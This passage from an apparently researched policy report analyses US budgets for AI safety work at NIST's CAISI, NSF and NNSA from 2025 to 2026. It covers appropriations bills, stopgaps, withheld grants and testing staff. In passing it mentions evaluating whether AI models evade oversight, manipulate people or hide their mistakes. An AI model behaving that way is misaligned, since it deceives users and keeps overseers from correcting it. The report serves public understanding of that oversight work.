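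The proposed cuts to laboratory programs totaled $145 million, nine times the increase for AI. The biotechnology cut alone would have more than covered that increase, so the White House was cutting mainly to shrink NIST, not to fund CAISI. But the administration did move some money toward its stated priority, which it had not done in its fiscal 2026 request.

The new cuts would also have done less damage to the expertise CAISI borrows from the rest of NIST. A year earlier, NIST had proposed cutting 556 laboratory positions. This time it would have kept all 130 positions in quantum science and all 150 in biotechnology, and cut contracts, grants, supplies and equipment instead. NIST biologists could still have reviewed CAISI's test questions, but they would have had less money for experiments to check them.

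NIST seems to have met the $55 million minimum for AI in fiscal 2026, which its late spend plan had left unclear. According to the table, it budgeted $56 million, $5 million more than the year before. It also raised the number of AI positions from 81 to 93, while positions across its research account fell from 2,675 to 2,450.

### $27 million or $28 million for CAISI

NIST put CAISI's existing budget at $11 million and asked for $16.053 million more, for a rounded total of $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems, to find out what they could do, where they were vulnerable and whether they threatened national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values."

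Other official figures put CAISI's total at $28 million instead of $27 million. The difference probably comes from a $947,000 adjustment, mostly for inflation, which would bring the increase for all of NIST's AI work to exactly $17 million. Adding that $17 million to CAISI's existing $11 million gives $28 million. But CAISI accounts for only about a fifth of NIST's AI budget, so its share of the adjustment would be less than $200,000, and $27 million is the better figure.

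It is unclear how much of the $5 million would go to safety. NIST could use it to publish the results of cyber and weapons-related tests. It could also check models for censorship or political slant, as CAISI had already done with DeepSeek's models. Checks of that kind may be worthwhile, but they reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Spending the whole $5 million on them would use nearly a third of CAISI's increase.

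### Staff, contracts and reports

NIST wanted 34 new positions for the expansion. They might well have doubled CAISI's staff, although NIST did not give the office's current headcount. The list includes five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, four research engineers, two "senior cyber offense" specialists and two physical scientists, who could be chemists. None of the job titles mentions biology, even though NIST gave biological threats as one reason for the increase. It may have expected to keep borrowing biologists from its own laboratories and other agencies.

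NIST budgeted an annual salary of either $143,913 or $169,279 for every position except three in administrative and technical support. The higher salary is less than 60% of what H.R. 9363, the bill to establish CAISI in law, would allow for the office's most sought-after experts. The request would therefore have let CAISI hire many more people but done little to close the pay gap with AI companies.

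NIST would have spent about $5.1 million of the increase on salaries and benefits in the first year, assuming that the new positions were vacant for a quarter of the year on average. Another $8.8 million would have gone to research contracts, other outside services, equipment and a combined category for communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges. NIST did not list computing separately but could have paid for it under several of those headings. It therefore planned to buy much of CAISI's extra capacity from outside, which would have been faster than hiring and partly avoided the pay problem.

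NIST also told Congress how many reports it expected to publish on rapid tests and evaluations of frontier models.

| Reports published per year | FY2027 | FY2028 | FY2029 | FY2030 | FY2031 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Without the increase | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the increase, CAISI's budget would grow by almost 150 percent, but the number of reports would only double in the first year. That is reasonable, because the office would still be hiring and some tests would presumably remain classified or go only to developers. The number of reports is a poor measure of the work, since a short comparison of Chinese chatbots counts as much as a months-long study of whether a model can help make a nerve agent. But Congress can still use the target to check whether CAISI is publishing, since even the lower target is four reports.

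The request also included a new government-wide grant policy that could limit what CAISI's outside partners publish. It would bar grant recipients from using federal money to publish research results unless a statute specifically required publication or a federal agency had approved it in advance. The administration argued that taxpayers should not pay for research and then pay again to publish and read it. The policy probably would not affect reports that CAISI posts itself. But a university that developed a new test with NIST grant money might need permission to use that money to publish it, even though outside researchers need to examine a test before relying on it.

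### How much of its AI money NIST had used

NIST's spending in fiscal 2025 gives some reason to doubt that it could have used the increase quickly. That year it committed $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it had for AI, or 75 percent, compared with 97 percent in quantum science and 98 percent in biotechnology. NIST did not explain the difference. Vacancies alone probably don't account for it, since all three programs used about equally little staff time relative to their number of positions.

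The unused money did not expire. NIST planned to commit $70.0 million to AI in fiscal 2026, about $14 million more than that year's AI appropriation. If it did, the $73 million requested for fiscal 2027 would be only about 4 percent more than it had committed the year before. CAISI could still grow much faster, because the fiscal 2027 increase was meant for it and the unused money may have belonged mostly to other AI programs. NIST did not say how much of that money was CAISI's.

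This weakens the case that CAISI was short of money in 2025, when staff cuts, a hiring freeze and a change of mission probably limited it more than its budget did. It does not show that $11 million was enough in 2026, because an office can leave money unspent while it isn't allowed to hire, then find that it can't afford enough people once it is.

### The risks in the request

NIST wrote that CAISI's tests would cover "cybersecurity and chemical/biological-related threats" and that CAISI would also analyze frontier Chinese models and their vulnerabilities and assess AI progress in the United States and around the world. NIST did not list loss of control. It also did not list radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Action Plan had included, although the Energy Department has far more expertise in those than CAISI.

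It is harder to explain why NIST did not mention the interpretability, controllability or steerability of AI systems when it justified its AI increase. Seven months earlier, in September 2025, Vought and Kratsios had told agencies to emphasize all three in their fiscal 2027 budget proposals. NIST may have considered them a matter for NSF and DARPA, but the Action Plan had also given CAISI a supporting role in research on them.

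NIST did not commit CAISI to studying loss of control, but CAISI could still use the money for it. NIST wanted to improve tests of how AI systems behave in "dynamic and unpredictable real-world environments," and five evaluation scientists could spend some of their time checking whether models evade oversight.

NIST justified the increase mainly on the grounds of economic competition. It said the expansion would speed up innovation, encourage other countries to adopt American AI and help the United States achieve "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors." That argument may have been more persuasive to budget officials than a warning about catastrophic risk. It could also lead CAISI to favor promoting American AI over security tests.

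### A House bill that matched the laboratory cuts

The House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce, Justice, Science bill on a party-line vote on May 13, 2026. Democrats objected to provisions in the Commerce and Justice sections (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Two days later, the committee sent the bill to the full House as H.R. 8845, along with House Report 119-652 (House Appropriations Committee, 2026). The House still had not passed the bill six months after the committee vote.

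H.R. 8845 would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is $119 million less than in fiscal 2026 and about $4 million less than the White House requested. The White House also wanted to eliminate the $175 million for the manufacturing centers, but the committee kept it in full.

The committee had done almost the same thing a year earlier. House appropriators have often rejected the White House's proposed science cuts. Their new bill, for example, would give NSF about $7 billion, against a request of about $4 billion. But for two years in a row, they have not rejected the proposed cuts to NIST's laboratories.

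The bill would cut the laboratories' funding by 14 percent while reducing total funding by less than 1 percent. It would provide $77.3 billion, $670 million less than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The laboratories received about 1 percent of the total in fiscal 2026, but their loss equals nearly 18 percent of the net reduction. The committee said the bill "right-sizes federal agencies" while investing in efforts to counter China. NIST's tests of Chinese models seem to serve the aim of countering China, but the committee evidently treated the laboratories that support those tests as a place to cut.

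There is no confirmed figure for CAISI in the House committee's plan, so the laboratory total is the best available number. That total leaves room for a large increase for CAISI, which at $27 million would take less than 4 percent of it. But if the committee accepted the whole AI request, NIST's other research would be left with about $652 million, roughly $136 million less than in fiscal 2026.

### A Senate draft six weeks into the fiscal year

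The Senate committee took much longer, releasing the text of its bill on November 12, six weeks into fiscal 2027 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The previous year, it had approved its bill in July. The committee marked the new text as a draft for its own use, and the first page still had a June date with the day left blank (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). This suggests that the committee had meant to finish the bill before the summer. When it released the text, it had not scheduled a vote.

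The draft would provide about $1.1 billion for NIST, according to a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary names AI, quantum science, emerging technologies and advanced manufacturing as fields in which NIST and NSF should help the country lead. It does not mention CAISI.

| In millions of dollars | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | House bill | Senate draft |
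|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory programs | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725 | — |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 0 | 175 | — |
| NIST total, with earmarks | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | — | about 1,100* |
| CAISI | up to 10 | 27 | — | — |

A dash means there is no confirmed figure. *The Senate total may or may not include earmarks.

The Senate's $1.1 billion is nearly $250 million above the request, but the laboratories' share is hard to infer from it. If the figure excludes earmarks and the committee kept NIST's manufacturing programs at $212 million, the laboratories could receive between about $710 million and $850 million, depending on rounding and on how much went to buildings. The low end would be a slightly larger cut than the House's, while the high end would keep their funding roughly level. If the figure includes earmarks, the laboratories would get less.

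The introduction to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents support for NIST, NSF and the weather agency as a way to strengthen American competitiveness through research in AI and other strategic fields, but does not single out AI safety. There is no confirmed amount for CAISI here either. A flat sum with instructions similar to the previous year's would not be surprising.

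The draft may do more to make sure that agencies spend what Congress gives them. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, found that the Senate bills added or strengthened reporting requirements, including on spending plans. The group considered these rules useful but wanted tougher ones. NIST's experience supports the case for tougher rules, since its fiscal 2026 plan was more than three months late despite a deadline.

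### The autumn stopgap

Congress knew by the summer that it would not finish the spending bills on time. On August 2, Senate appropriators announced a bipartisan stopgap that added some White House requests to an earlier House version and blocked a proposed rule on federal grants, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). Fischler (2026), in *Funding deal could spare agencies another shutdown fight*, described the rule as an overhaul of how the government decides on grants. Heckman (2026) reported on September 1, in *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*, that the House had passed the stopgap. It keeps agencies open through December 11.

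The law contains no confirmed special funding for CAISI. Its technology provisions include extensions of the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal cyber defense system and a law on sharing information about cyberattacks, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The fund previously paid for an AI safety project at NIST, but extending it does not mean more money for that project.

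The stopgap's 72 days provide about $2.2 million at CAISI's existing rate of $11 million a year, compared with $5.3 million at $27 million a year. Congress could make up the difference later in a full-year bill, but that would not restore the lost hiring time. NIST had assumed that its 34 new employees would work an average of nine months of the year. Even if Congress had approved the money on December 11, NIST would have had to hire them all almost immediately to meet that assumption.

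The laboratories had more to gain from the delay. The stopgap kept their funding at roughly the fiscal 2026 rate, which gave them about $23 million more over 72 days than the White House request or the House bill would have. CAISI gets some indirect benefit because it depends on the laboratories' experts.

Senator Patty Murray, the committee's top Democrat, regretted that the stopgap did not restrict "pocket rescissions," Roll Call reported. In a pocket rescission, the president asks Congress to cancel funding so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress has to respond. CAISI is fairly safe from this tactic because NIST's research money does not expire. OMB could still delay the money, as it did in early 2026.

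### The talks on December 6

As the deadline approached, few people in Congress expected to finish the regular bills. "Everybody's talking about a continuing resolution," said Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, who expected it to last until February or March. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the White House had suggested an end date of March 31, while some Democrats preferred February.

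On November 23, the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of exceptions, known as anomalies, that it wanted in the next stopgap funding bill. Anomalies let an agency spend above its previous rate or start something new, so the White House could have used the list to request CAISI's increase early. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*, reported requests for $5 billion for missile defense, more than $21 billion for submarines, $2 billion for NASA's Moon program and $70 million for tracking biological threats and infectious diseases. He did not mention CAISI, though the list could include a smaller request for it.

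The $16 million for CAISI would have been small compared with these sums, and few in Congress would have objected to its cost. If the White House did leave the money out, it was willing to let the expansion wait until spring. CAISI's lack of a permanent director was a practical reason to wait, though a new director would have found it easier to recruit with an approved budget.

The argument in Congress was mostly about the war with Iran. In November, four senators (three Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders) said that any stopgap must bar the administration from using the money to continue the war. By December 3, both parties were more hopeful of avoiding a shutdown, according to *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding gov't shutdown before Dec 11 deadline*, a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published on December 6. Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic appropriator, said his colleagues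 agreed that they did not need to shut down the government. Some Republicans were willing to accept limits on the war to avoid a shutdown.

Majority Leader John Thune had scheduled a procedural vote for early the following week on a House bill that could be used to pass the agreement. He said negotiators needed to produce text before Monday, December 7, to meet the deadline. They had not announced a final agreement by December 6.

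A lapse in funding would affect NIST more directly than the two earlier shutdowns of 2026 because this time NIST had no full-year budget. Trump had signed the agency's full-year fiscal 2026 budget a week before the first shutdown began, and the second, from February 14 to April 30, affected only the Department of Homeland Security, one of CAISI's partners in weapons-related testing. NIST could perhaps have kept some researchers at work with money left over from earlier years, but its budget plan assumed that none would be left by October.

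If the next stopgap lasts into February or March, a different Congress will write the final bill. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and will take control in January. H.R. 8845 and H.R. 9363 will lapse if they have not become law by then, though negotiators can reuse the text of either. A Democratic House committee would probably be less willing to cut NIST's laboratories by 14 percent. Its approach to CAISI is harder to predict, because the Trump administration proposed the office's larger budget and many Democrats also support it.

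A stopgap through March 31 would cover half of the fiscal year. Even if Congress then approved the full $27 million, people hired for the 34 new positions could work at most six months of fiscal 2027. If Congress instead extended the stopgap for the whole year, as it did in fiscal 2025, the laboratories would probably keep about $115 million more than the White House requested for them, while CAISI would begin a fourth year with a budget of about $10 million.

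## The National Science Foundation, 2025 to 2026: AI safety research under proposed cuts

Congress never gave CAISI much money, but it gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, more than twice the White House's request. NSF finished the year with more than $1 billion of its research money unawarded. The Action Plan gave NSF a role in research on AI interpretability and robustness, but no money for it. NSF does not publish a total for AI safety, so the effect of the budget disputes on safety research has to be inferred from broader figures.

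### Two requests for less than half of NSF's budget

For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $3.9 billion for NSF, 57 percent less than the year before. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved $9.0 billion and the House committee $7.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The final figure was much closer to the Senate's.

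In April 2026, the White House made nearly the same request for fiscal 2027. The House committee again proposed $7 billion. The Senate committee's November draft would give NSF about $8.83 billion, slightly more than it received for 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. For now, the stopgap law keeps NSF's funding at roughly its 2026 level.

| NSF funding, in millions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
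|---|---:|---:|
| Enacted the year before | 9,060 | 8,750 |
| White House request | 3,903 | 3,963 |
| AI research within the request | 655.2 | 655.2 |
| House committee bill | 7,000 | about 7,000 |
| Senate committee bill or draft | 9,000 | about 8,830 |
| Enacted | 8,750 | none by December 6 |

Congress gave NSF $310 million less in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. The 2025 total included $234 million in emergency construction money that Trump had refused to release. Excluding that money, the cut was less than 1 percent.

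Congress kept the main research account level at about $7.18 billion and cut science education by 20 percent. It also accepted the White House's figure of $355 million for NSF's staff and operations account, a 21 percent cut. That account pays the people who organize reviews and issue grants, so the cut may have contributed to the slow pace of awards later in the year, though NSF has not given it as a reason.

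The Senate committee told NSF to spend at least as much on AI as in fiscal 2024. It also expressed support for research on the "transparency, interpretability, and explainability of AI" but did not specify an amount. The House committee expressed general support for AI research.

### Protecting the AI line while cutting the research around it

The White House's first outline of the 2026 budget, in May 2025, would have kept funding for AI and quantum science at current levels, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). NSF then requested $655.2 million for AI, $19.6 million more than it had planned to spend in fiscal 2024.

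A year later, NSF again requested $655.2 million for AI. Its requests for quantum science and biotechnology were also unchanged, which suggests that it reused the earlier figures. By then the AI figure was no longer an increase. The House Science Committee noted that it was below NSF's plan for fiscal 2025, so AI spending must have grown in the meantime.

Even so, AI would have fared far better than the rest of the agency, with its share of NSF's budget rising from 7 percent in fiscal 2024 to about 17 percent under either request. NSF calculates its AI line by adding up grants from across its directorates, the divisions that fund particular fields, rather than funding AI through a separate account. It can therefore raise the line while cutting every directorate that contributes to it.

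In its fiscal 2026 request, NSF proposed raising AI funding in the Directorate for Mathematical and Physical Sciences from $73.1 million to $90.1 million while cutting the directorate's total budget by two-thirds. Funding for the directorate's other work would therefore fall by more than two-thirds.

| In millions of dollars | Fiscal 2024 plan | Fiscal 2026 request | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
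| Mathematical and physical sciences: AI | 73.1 | 90.1 | +23% |
| Mathematical and physical sciences: all other work | 1,481.1 | 425.2 | −71% |
| NSF: AI | 635.7 | 655.2 | +3% |
| NSF: all other work | 8,424.3 | 3,248.0 | −61% |

Under the proposed budget, a mathematician with a grant labeled as AI research might have kept their funding, but one who studied statistics or optimization without mentioning AI would have been at serious risk of losing it. AI researchers use both fields constantly. For instance, to show why a neural network fails on unfamiliar data, they often need new statistical methods before a bigger model.

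The AI line can also grow without any new AI research if a directorate decides that more of its existing grants involve AI. NSF warned in a footnote that the amounts may overlap with those for other topics, so it can count one grant as both AI and quantum science. It is unclear how much of the proposed $17 million increase in mathematics and physics would have been new work.

That $17 million and another $2.6 million in the social sciences account for the whole increase in NSF's AI line. AI funding in the rest of the agency, including the computing directorate, would have stayed level in total. But the computing directorate's overall budget would have shrunk by 65 percent, from $989 million to $346 million. To keep its AI grants, it would have had to give up most of its work on subjects such as computer security, programming languages and hardware. Some of that work also matters for AI safety,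 since keeping an AI agent from misusing a computer requires knowing how to secure the computer.

In its fiscal 2027 request, the White House proposed eliminating NSF's social sciences directorate. NSF's AI total did not change, although the agency had planned a year earlier for that directorate to provide $15 million of it. Either other directorates would have made up the difference or nobody had recalculated the figure. These grants may be small, but social scientists are well placed to study whether a model manipulates people or whether human supervisors notice its mistakes.

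The proposed cuts would also have affected students. For fiscal 2026, the White House requested $127 million for NSF's graduate research fellowships, while the Senate committee recommended $285 million. The White House also proposed cutting CyberCorps, which pays for cybersecurity students' education in return for government service, from $63 million to $21.7 million. CyberCorps is especially valuable to CAISI because it commits graduates with the background CAISI needs to government jobs.

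NSF expected to fund 7 percent of competitive proposals under the fiscal 2027 request, down from 18 percent. The rate for AI proposals might have been higher than average, but young researchers choosing a field or a country to work in would probably notice the overall rate.

This approach was better for safety researchers who already had AI grants than an equal cut to every field would have been. But it was a poor way to expand safety research, because it left fewer students to train and fewer specialists in related fields to recruit.

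### What NSF spends on AI safety

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI as a "Frontier Initiative", but its table of contents has no separate entry for AI safety, interpretability or evaluation. The closest thing to a dedicated safety program was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which NSF opened in 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). It offered about $20 million for research on making machine-learning systems reliably safe, including in situations their designers did not foresee.

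The first awards from that program, in October 2023, totaled $10.9 million. NSF stopped taking applications in January 2024 and does not appear to have opened another round since. The grants run for several years, so some of the research probably continued through 2025 and 2026.

Other safety work is spread across the agency. In 2024, NSF awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service that lets researchers examine and alter the internal workings of large open models. The service directly supports interpretability research, and few university groups could afford the equipment alone. NSF and NIST also jointly fund the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, led by the University of Maryland, with $20 million over five years from 2023. The institute also works on topics beyond safety, such as how the public takes part in decisions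 about AI. A long-running NSF cybersecurity program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, has funded research on attacks against machine learning models.

These sums can't be added together to get an annual safety budget because they cover different periods, some include money from partners, and only part of the work concerns safety. As a rough guide, the $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, spread over two years, would equal about 1.6 percent of NSF's 2024 AI spending each year. The true share for safety is presumably higher, because NSF's general computing programs also fund safety research.

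A fuller count would require searching NSF's public list of awards for grants whose summaries mention topics such as interpretability or adversarial attacks. The result would depend heavily on the search terms. "Robustness" might mean resistance to a hacker or a robot's ability to cope with rain, and "evaluation" appears in the description of almost any research project. The grants could be sorted by hand, but two careful readers would probably produce different totals.

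NSF's larger AI announcements are a poor measure of its funding for AI safety. In July 2025, it announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a central hub, with Capital One and Intel as partners. The institutes are to work on mental health, materials discovery, science education, human-AI collaboration and drug development. Some of this work will involve safety, since a chatbot for people with mental illness has to behave reliably. But the main purpose is to make AI useful in these fields, so counting the whole $100 million as safety research would greatly overstate the amount.

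### The National AI Research Resource

Safety researchers at universities often lack the computing power they need. To study how a large model represents a lie, for example, a researcher has to run the model thousands of times and record what happens inside it. Since January 2024, NSF has led a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing time, data and AI models. Technology companies and other federal agencies contribute many of these resources.

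For fiscal 2026, the House committee recommended $25 million for the pilot and the Senate committee recommended $30 million. Congress settled on $30 million. Researchers and teachers at American universities and nonprofits can apply, as can federal laboratories and some small companies with federal grants. The pilot's early calls for projects emphasized safe and trustworthy AI, but it also supports work in areas such as medicine, agriculture and climate. None of the $30 million is reserved for safety, so an interpretability project may have to compete with a drug discovery project.

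If an advanced AI chip costs $3 an hour to rent, $30 million would pay for about 1,140 chips running all year, with nothing left for staff or data. That is plenty for many academic experiments on open models but far too little to train anything close to a frontier model. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version of the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $430 million a year.

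Academic researchers can study the internal workings of a model whose developer has released it, but companies keep those of their most capable models private, and more computing time from the pilot would not change that. CAISI has agreements with some of those companies, which is one reason university research cannot fully replace government testing.

### Canceled grants

NSF also canceled grants it had already awarded. In the spring of 2025, it ended a large number that it said did not match its priorities, giving diversity programs and research on misinformation as examples. *Congress Approved $8.75 Billion for NSF* (Griffin, 2026), a May 2026 post on a grant-writing company's blog, put the total at 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion. If that sum is the original value of the grants, it overstates the amount cut, because universities had already spent part of the money.

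Griffin blamed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Trump set up when he returned to office. Federal records later supported part of this account. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) found that DOGE had initiated terminations across the agency and that the White House also appeared to have flagged grants to cut. Political officials were therefore undoing decisions that NSF normally makes after outside scientists review the proposals.

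These totals do not show how many of the grants concerned AI safety. Given the stated targets, a project on racial bias in hiring software or on detecting AI-written fake news could easily have fallen into a disfavored category, while a project on making neural networks resistant to attack would have been less likely to attract attention. NSF could also lose safety research by accident, for example if it canceled a training program whose students worked on it.

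The administration terminated some grants because of which university held them. A court ruled that it had acted illegally when it terminated Harvard's. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, May 2026) reported that NSF also seemed to be limiting the new grants that certain universities received, for unclear reasons. Researchers can challenge the cancellation of an existing grant in court, but it is much harder to prove that NSF would have funded a proposal it never approved.

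### The money NSF held back in 2026

NSF committed $6.4 billion in research funds in fiscal 2026, down 23 percent from $8.3 billion the year before, according to data from the monitoring group Grant Witness in the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). The number of awards fell faster, from 10,937 in fiscal 2024 to 8,647 in 2025 and 6,218 in 2026.

Reports differ on how much money NSF held back. *Nature* reported about $1 billion, which it said NSF was keeping for a White House initiative called Grand Research Challenges. The *New York Times* later put the withheld research money at $1.4 billion. In August, OMB estimated that NSF would carry $1.7 billion in unused research money into fiscal 2027. The larger figures may include money that NSF failed to award for other reasons, or that it would have carried over anyway. (The *Times* figure also has nothing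 to do with the $1.4 billion in Griffin's count of canceled grants.)

An NSF spokesperson, Mike England, told the *Times* that the agency had carried the money over to invest in priorities "aligned with broader administration initiatives." NSF had therefore chosen to wait, and was not claiming that it lacked good proposals or the staff to process them.

By the middle of the year, NSF had cut the budgets of hundreds of research programs, some by as much as 30 percent, and the biology directorate had lost $200 million, according to Eos, a magazine covering earth and space science. Staff were told in a memo not to tell grant holders anything about the cuts. People inside the agency suspected that the money was for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion program that NSF had announced in May to fund independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. It is unclear how X-Labs and Grand Research Challenges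 divided the money, or how much either has received.

Congress had tried to prevent large shifts of this kind by directing that no research directorate fall more than 5 percent below its fiscal 2024 level. Widder (2026) calculated in *IMHO*, a commentary on NSF's budget, that all six traditional research directorates fell below that floor. Together they lost $860 million, or 16 percent, even though the research account was the same size as in 2024. The technology and partnerships directorate, which supports work closer to commercial use, grew by 46 percent. About two-thirds of what the six directorates lost went elsewhere, mostly to cross-disciplinary programs, agency support and polar research.

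There is a case for what NSF did. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, a September letter to scientists, Stone (2026) wrote that the agency wanted to support ambitious research across several fields and use AI to speed up discovery. Stone, NSF's chief of staff, was performing the duties of its director. Large teams can attempt projects that a single professor with two students cannot. Independent teams might also include safety groups outside universities, which have had trouble fitting into NSF's usual grants. In August, NSF released 12 calls for proposals worth more than $1.5 billion, so it clearly intended to spend heavily later.

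Any money from a call for proposals takes time to reach researchers, however, because they have to apply and reviewers have to read the applications. A laboratory that runs out of money in the meantime may lose the people it would need for the new project. The administration was also departing from the plan Congress had approved.

### The response from Congress and the courts

At a House hearing on July 22, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, asked Kratsios where the nearly $1 billion was. "I'm not familiar with those details, I would refer you to NSF," he replied. Two days later, *Nature* reported on Grand Research Challenges, a program led by Kratsios's office that included $300 million taken from mathematics and the physical sciences.

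Lofgren and Representative George Whitesides wrote to Kratsios on August 6 that he appeared to have misled the committee. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) published the letter, in which the two demanded a briefing by August 14 on the program, its funding and the White House's influence over NSF. Whitesides had also asked whether anyone in Kratsios's office was involved in approving grants. Kratsios denied involvement in individual grants and, when asked about groups of grants, said he did not know what that meant. Lofgren and Whitesides said they had documents showing that his office was influencing NSF's calls for proposals, and possibly some grant decisions.

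The two Democrats could not force Kratsios to answer because their party was in the minority. Lofgren objected again after Stone's letter in September. She questioned whether Stone and Kratsios had the authority to make such changes without Congress (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives*, 2026). NSF also lacked oversight from the National Science Board, which approves its major awards. Trump had dismissed all 22 board members in April, and their seats were still empty in July.

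In their fiscal 2027 draft, Republican-led Senate appropriators criticized the administration for ignoring the limit on cuts to directorates, rejected the elimination of the social sciences directorate and added requirements for NSF to release calls for proposals on time. The House bill has fewer protections. The Senate's approach would help most if negotiators put the limits in the law itself, since the administration has already disregarded a direction from Congress on the same subject.

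NSF's appropriation makes a legal challenge harder. Quinn (2026) explained in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that the agency has two years to commit its research money, so it did not have to return the unspent part to the Treasury in September. But the Impoundment Control Act restricts delays even when money is not about to expire. An agency may hold money back to prepare for contingencies or to achieve savings, but generally not because the administration prefers a different policy. England's explanation comes close to such a policy preference. Still, no court appears to have ruled on the withheld money, and NSF could argue that it was planning how to use the funds within the time Congress allowed.

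Like the NSF, the National Institutes of Health started the year slowly, but it spent its entire budget of around $34 billion for outside research. Noam Ross of Grant Witness told AIP that the difference between the two agencies showed how much restrictions in spending laws matter.

### The effect on AI research

NSF has not published how much AI money it awarded in fiscal 2026, so the withholding's effect on AI research is uncertain. If AI grants fell by the same 23 percent as NSF's research awards overall, an AI portfolio the size of 2024's would have lost about $146 million. AI was a White House priority, so the real loss may have been smaller, and some AI programs may have grown.

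NSF may not have shielded AI completely. The computing directorate, which funds much of the basic research on AI, was among the six that fell below Congress's floor. The mathematics and physics directorate, which had $73 million in AI funding in 2024, reportedly lost $300 million to the White House program. But the technology directorate, which was growing, had almost as much AI funding as mathematics and physics.

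Safety research was probably more exposed to cuts than AI research as a whole. University groups working on it tend to depend on ordinary grants from the computing and mathematics directorates, and NSF was making fewer of those. The new money seems more likely to go to using AI as a scientific tool. A project that uses AI to design a new battery would fit Stone's description of NSF's aims more easily than one on whether an AI model hides its mistakes.

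NSF has until September 30, 2027, to award the money it carried over. Once Democrats take control of the House in January, Lofgren will have more power to find out where that money is going.

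## AI testing money at other departments, 2025 to 2026

NSF pays for research, while CAISI tests companies' newest models on about $11 million a year. Other agencies also test frontier models, so CAISI's budget understates the federal effort. A defender of that budget could argue that the most sensitive tests belong to agencies that already employ nuclear weapons designers and professional hackers. No public figure from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover the other agencies' testing alone, so nobody outside government can say how much it adds.

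Most of the large sums that these departments label "AI" pay for applying AI to science, weapons design or cyber defense, or for trying to make AI dependable enough for the military and other agencies to use. The first group gets much more than the second. Neither shows whether a new frontier model is dangerous or misbehaves, which is the purpose of a safety evaluation.

### Nuclear tests at the Energy Department

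The best-documented testing outside NIST is at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal. In 2025, NNSA told the House Armed Services Committee that it was using red-teaming to reduce the risk of an adversary or terrorist misusing AI. That August, it was working with Anthropic on a tool to detect when an AI model gives out dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons, according to *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025). The tool is a safeguard rather than an evaluation, but both require people who know which facts about nuclear weapons are secret.

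In its fiscal 2026 request, the Department of Energy (2025) named AI as a technology that could help the United States detect nuclear proliferation or help other countries and terrorists avoid detection. A year later, the department's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* promised "timely evaluations" of frontier models' nuclear and radiological knowledge and capabilities. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) planned to study both open and proprietary models.

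This work falls under the Nuclear Threat Science budget line, which received $148.0 million in fiscal 2026. The White House requested $200.1 million for fiscal 2027, 35 percent more. The line also pays for experiments on nuclear materials, assessments of foreign weapons and new reactors, and research on how to disable a terrorist's bomb. NNSA does not say how much of the line goes to AI. A 10 percent share would be about $15 million in fiscal 2026, more than CAISI's whole budget, while a 2 percent share would be about $3 million.

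NNSA justified the requested increase mainly by citing reactors, materials and weapons assessments. It also cited a study of whether AI tools could defeat current rules for protecting nuclear information. Congress had not approved the increase by December 6. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its Energy and Water bill, which funds NNSA, on November 12, but there is no confirmed figure for this budget line.

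NNSA also has money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which had earlier supported an AI safety project at NIST. The $28.4 million award, described in the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, began in December 2025 and covers three projects: wildfire mapping, software for radiological emergencies, and computing infrastructure to build and test AI models for nuclear security. The fund does not publish how the money is divided, but an equal split would give the AI project about $9.5 million. Part of that project is building AI tools for NNSA's own use. The fund lists $7.8 million as obligated so far across all three projects.

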